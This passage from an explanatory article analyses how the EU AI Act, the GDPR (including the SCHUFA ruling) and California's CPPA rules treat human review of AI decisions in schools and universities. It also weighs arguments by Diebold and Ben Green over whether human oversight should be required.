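The exemption for confirming a proctor's suspicion is hard to reconcile with that rule. In the Commission's example, the AI compares a student's typing and mouse movements with known patterns of cheating, which looks very much like profiling. The proctor already suspects the student before consulting the AI, but a report full of highlighted anomalies could easily turn a weak suspicion into an accusation.

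Some systems are illegal even with human review. Since February 2025, the Act has banned software that infers students' emotions, for instance from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the reviewer must be able to:

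- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system safely.

Schools and universities have their own duties as "deployers", the Act's word for organisations that use a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support those people. They must also monitor how the system works, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell students that the system is being used on them, even if it only assists a human decision.

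These requirements cover most of what went wrong in the cases so far, but their wording is loose. A Wisconsin counsellor could disregard a red dropout label but couldn't remove it, and a supplier could argue that this is enough because of the "or" in "disregard, override or reverse". Neither article sets a minimum time for a review or requires the reviewer to record a reason for an override. "Necessary support" could include enough time, but a court or regulator would have to interpret it that way.

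The rule on automation bias is weaker still. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that reviewers be able to stay aware of the bias, and in Vicente and Matute's experiments, warning people that an AI made mistakes had mixed results. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that accurate systems are harder to supervise because people who trust a system are less likely to detect its failures. The post goes too far in saying that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge such problems, since the article names automation bias.

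The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on an identification, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act has no such rule for a cheating flag or a failing mark.

### The new timetable

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect in July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties for education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU said it did this because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

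Many existing systems will have longer to comply. If a supplier puts a system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly, and the supplier can keep selling the same model to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For example, a private university and a state university might both buy the same proctoring software in 2028, which the supplier first sold in 2026. The state university has until August 2030 if its country treats it as a public authority, while the private university may never have to comply if the design stays the same. This gives suppliers a reason not to redesign old products, even when a better review screen would help.

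The same regulation weakened a separate duty to train staff, which applies to all AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level of it. Reviewers of high-risk systems must still be competent.

### The right to an explanation

A student can also demand an explanation if a school or university bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects them. The European Commission's *Article 86* requires the institution to explain clearly the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a person made the final decision.

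It is unclear whether students have this right yet. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, and the postponement doesn't mention Article 86. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so a university that refused a request today would have a plausible defence.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision, but no right to have anyone reconsider it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

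### Europe's test of real review

The right to contest a decision comes from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies to public and private schools and universities throughout the EU. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an institution relies on a contract or consent, the student has the right to have a person intervene, to give their own view and to contest the result.

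Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the article through token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA's software calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and a bank then refused a woman's application. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise neither company would have been responsible for the automated part, because SCHUFA hadn't refused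 the loan and the bank hadn't calculated the score.

The same reasoning could cover a company that scores applicants for a university. It is less clear how the ruling applies when a university runs its own software, because the case involved two separate organisations.

People subject to such decisions can also ask how the software reached its result. AlgoSoc reports that Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the court, read the GDPR as requiring an explanation of the method and the reasons for a particular result. The court itself confirmed a right to an explanation in another credit case in 2025.

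### California's test

California's rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to the National Law Review, a decision counts as having human involvement only if a person:

1. knows how to interpret and use the technology's output;
2. reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

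If any of these is missing, the business has made an automated decision. The rules cover decisions about "education enrollment or opportunities", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Syrenis, which sells privacy software, lists the decisions in this category as admission, the award of credentials, suspension and expulsion, so an ordinary mark would probably not be covered.

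From 1 January 2027, a business that makes such decisions automatically has to tell people beforehand and explain the decision if they ask. The date comes from *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), published by the state's privacy agency, the CPPA. JD Supra's *California’s 2026 CCPA Regulations* adds that people can opt out unless an exception applies, and lists an appeal with human review among the steps a business should take. One exception covers businesses that let people appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. Another covers admissions software that only assesses an applicant's ability, if it works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

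The rules cover few students because they generally apply only to for-profit businesses above a certain size. They cover a large commercial college, but not the University of California, which is public, or Stanford, which is a nonprofit. California's public schools, which teach most of the state's children, are also not covered.

### 200 applicants in an hour

In a constructed example, software ranks 200 applicants and recommends which of them to admit. An admissions officer approves all 200 recommendations in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each. Whether that counts as real review depends on what else she did and what she was allowed to do. The table gives a likely result for four versions of the story, first if she works for a large commercial college in California and then if she works for a European university:

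| What the officer did | California | European data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked "approve" without opening a file | Automated decision | Automated decision |
| Spent 5 seconds each on 180 clear cases and over 2 minutes each on 20 close ones | Automated for most of the 180, arguable for the 20 | Much the same |
| Read every file the week before, but wasn't allowed to change a recommendation | Automated decision | Automated decision |
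| Read every file the week before and could change anything, but treated a low ranking as nearly decisive | Probably a human decision | The ranking itself may count as the decision |

The second version shows why an average is a poor guide. The officer could reasonably spend more time on the close cases, but each applicant is entitled to a lawful decision, and the officer spent five seconds on each of the 180, including any who were rejected.

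In the last version, the two tests can give different results. California's depends on what the reviewer knew, did and had the power to do. After the SCHUFA ruling, the European test also depends on how strongly the score determined the outcome. If a careful officer gives the ranking too much weight, the review could satisfy California's rules, but the same decision at a European university could still count as automated.

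Approving all 200 doesn't by itself prove that the review was a sham, since she may have read the files beforehand and agreed with every recommendation. To defend itself, a university would need records of what she opened, what she was allowed to change and whether she had ever changed anything.

Under both tests, when human review is real, the student does not get the special rights that come with automated decisions, including the right under Article 22 to contest the result. The student is supposed to be better off with a real reviewer, but that reviewer may never have heard from them. The AI Act partly fills this gap, because its duty to inform students and its right to an explanation both apply even when the AI only assists a person.

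### Should the law require a reviewer?

In 2023 the US Department of Education published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning*, a report with no legal force. Its central recommendation was to keep humans in the loop. The department wanted educational technology to be more like an electric bike, whose rider stays in control, than a robot vacuum, which works unattended.

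In *The Department of Education Shouldn't Treat Human in the Loop*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Diebold objected to making a human in the loop the default for every use. She argued that a child with no adult at home to help would lose the benefit of an after-school AI tutor if a person had to take part in everything it did. She also described a plan to reorganise Boston's school buses with an algorithm from MIT. The old timetable gave poorer and minority students more than their share of early starts. The new one spread the desirable start times evenly across racial groups, but the district dropped it after a public outcry.

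Diebold is right about the tutor, and European law partly supports her, since its high-risk list doesn't include feedback that never affects a grade. The Boston example is less convincing because residents there made a political decision to reject a timetable for the whole district. Their rejection shows that people can turn down a fairer plan, but not what happens when a teacher reviews a recommendation about one student.

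The legal scholar Ben Green makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 such policies. He argues that people can't do what the policies require, which is to spot an algorithm's errors and override it only when it is wrong. In his view, the policies then do harm by making faulty systems look safe enough to use and shifting the blame for errors onto front-line staff. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a similar complaint in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

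Much of the evidence from education supports Green, including the Greek teachers who left obvious marking errors in place and the exam flags that nobody reviewed. But "can't" is too strong, because a teacher in Lowell exposed a fault that the state's checks had missed, and Baltimore County's safety staff recognised a false alarm in two minutes.

Green's worry about legitimising bad systems applies better to the GDPR and California's rules than to the AI Act. Under the first two, adding a real reviewer takes a decision out of the rules on automated decisions, so an institution can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who checks it. Under the AI Act, a reviewer doesn't change the system's classification, and the supplier still has to meet separate requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all,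 and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public has its say. A school district could gather that evidence by running a trial on old cases whose outcomes it knows, though few districts have the staff to run one.

Another reply is that review has a purpose besides accuracy. A student who faces a serious decision should be able to hear the reasons, give their side and get an answer from someone responsible. American law protects that opportunity in some cases. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court ruled that before a short suspension, a public school must normally tell the student the accusation, explain the evidence if the student denies it, and let the student respond. In *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), the court declined to require a hearing before a university dismissed a medical student for poor academic work. So a public-school pupil facing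 suspension over a cheating flag has a constitutional right to be heard, but a pupil who disputes a mark given by a machine usually doesn't.

Suppose a university's appeal panel corrects ten wrong rejections a year and wrongly admits ten other applicants. The error rate hasn't changed, but every applicant who appealed has had a chance to explain. Green could answer that a hearing is also a sham if the panel always defers to the software. That is true, and it is a good reason to insist that the panel has the authority to disagree and some record of having done so.

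This defence works for appeals, but not for checking every output. The officer who approves 200 recommendations hears from none of the applicants, however long she takes. An applicant whose grades fell while she was ill needs to know that software ranked her, and to be able to explain the illness to somebody who can change the result. The appeal also needs to be free, or it will mostly help families like those in Texas who can risk $50 on a second opinion.
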